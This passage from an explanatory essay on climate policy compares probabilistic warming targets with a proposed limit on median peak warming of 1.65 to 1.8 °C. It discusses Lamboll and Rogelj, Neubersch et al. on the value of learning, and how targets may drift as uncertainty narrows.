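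The uncertainty will narrow even without new discoveries in physics, because warming that is now forecast will have been measured. Lamboll and Rogelj imagine governments that choose a path in 2015 with a 90% chance of staying below 2 °C and review it in 2060. By then they know most of the warming, so they can emit more than they had planned and still have a 90% chance. In practice, countries review progress every five years, so the increase would come in small steps. The recalibration of MAGICC may already show one such step. The median warming consistent with a 90% chance rose by 0.037 °C, equivalent to about two years of current CO₂ emissions, though the change of scenarios could explain part of the rise.

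If governments chose an emissions path with a 90% chance of staying below 2 °C and never revised it, warming would pass 2 °C in one case out of ten. If they keep adjusting the path to maintain that 90% chance, they cut emissions faster when the climate proves sensitive and ease the cuts when it doesn't. Far fewer cases then end well above 2 °C, but most drift to just below it. Lamboll and Rogelj object that this amounts to stabilising warming at 2 °C, which countries deliberately ruled out when they strengthened the wording in the Paris Agreement. The agreement's separate requirement of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions this century only weakly limits the drift.

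*Operationalizing climate targets under learning* (Neubersch, Held and Otto, 2014) points out that new knowledge about the climate can have a negative value under a temperature target. Suppose the climate is equally likely to have a weak, medium or strong response to emissions, and staying below 2 °C would cost 1, 2 or 10 respectively. Before anyone knows the response, spending 2 is enough to meet a 66% target, because it keeps warming below the limit in two cases out of three. Once scientists find the answer, the government has to spend 1, 2 or 10, an average of 4.3. A government that cared only about meeting its target cheaply would therefore prefer not to find out. If no amount of spending could keep a strongly responding climate below 2 °C, learning that the response is strong would make the target impossible to meet.

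The extra spending prevents a breach in the third case, but improving on 66% doesn't count toward the target. Neubersch and colleagues prefer to weigh the cost of cutting emissions directly against the risk of exceeding the limit. This makes knowledge valuable again, because certainty about how temperature responds to CO₂ could cut the cost of climate policy by up to a third. The disadvantage is that someone has to put a monetary value on a given risk, which the target did not require.

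Fitzpatrick and Kelly (2017), in *Probabilistic Stabilization Targets*, are more optimistic about targets that cap the probability of passing a limit. In their model, weather shocks and uncertain climate sensitivity make temperature hard to control in the short run, but a planner who keeps learning eventually meets the target.

### The price of returning to a single value

Lamboll and Rogelj propose to restate "well below 2 °C" as a limit on median peak warming of 1.65 to 1.8 °C. An 83% chance of staying below 2 °C, given the knowledge available in 2015, corresponds to a median of 1.63 °C, and the IEA's use of a 66% chance of staying below 1.8 °C corresponds to about 1.65 °C. The upper end comes from a 66% chance of staying below 2 °C, which corresponds to 1.83 °C. They round this down to 1.8 °C because the probability has to be higher than 66%. The limit would no longer change, though scientists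 would still update the emissions allowed under it.

A limit on median warming would again give policymakers a single value, though one taken from a full distribution. If the median limit stayed at 1.65 °C, the chance of staying below 2 °C would rise from about 84% with today's uncertainty to 96% if the standard deviation fell to 0.20 °C. Governments could also compare the limit with measured warming more easily than they could check a probability.

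The median doesn't measure the risk of the worst outcomes. If scientists found that they had underestimated the uncertainty and the standard deviation was really 0.50 °C, a path with a median of 1.65 °C would still meet a target set for the median, but its probability of staying below 2 °C would be only 76%. A target that fixed that probability would have required faster emission cuts. Lamboll and Rogelj expect the uncertainty to shrink, which is reasonable over several decades, but the heat of 2023 showed that forecasters can be overconfident.

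The proposed range, 1.65 to 1.8 °C, is also wide. The upper end allows about 330 billion tonnes more CO₂ than the lower end, or eight years of emissions at the current rate, and reduces the chance of staying below 2 °C from 84% to 72%. Governments would still have to choose a number, and they could later change it. *Moving targets*, an economic study of climate policy when the dangerous level of warming is unknown, finds that future regulators will tend to relax existing plans even if they learn nothing new. A fixed median removes one excuse for relaxing them but can't prevent governments from doing so.

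Governments could combine the two kinds of target by requiring a median of no more than 1.65 °C and at least an 83% chance of staying below 2 °C. With today's uncertainty, the two conditions are almost equally strict. If uncertainty narrowed, the median limit would become the stricter one and prevent the drift towards 2 °C. If the standard deviation were 0.50 °C, the probability requirement would be stricter and would lower the permitted median to 1.52 °C.
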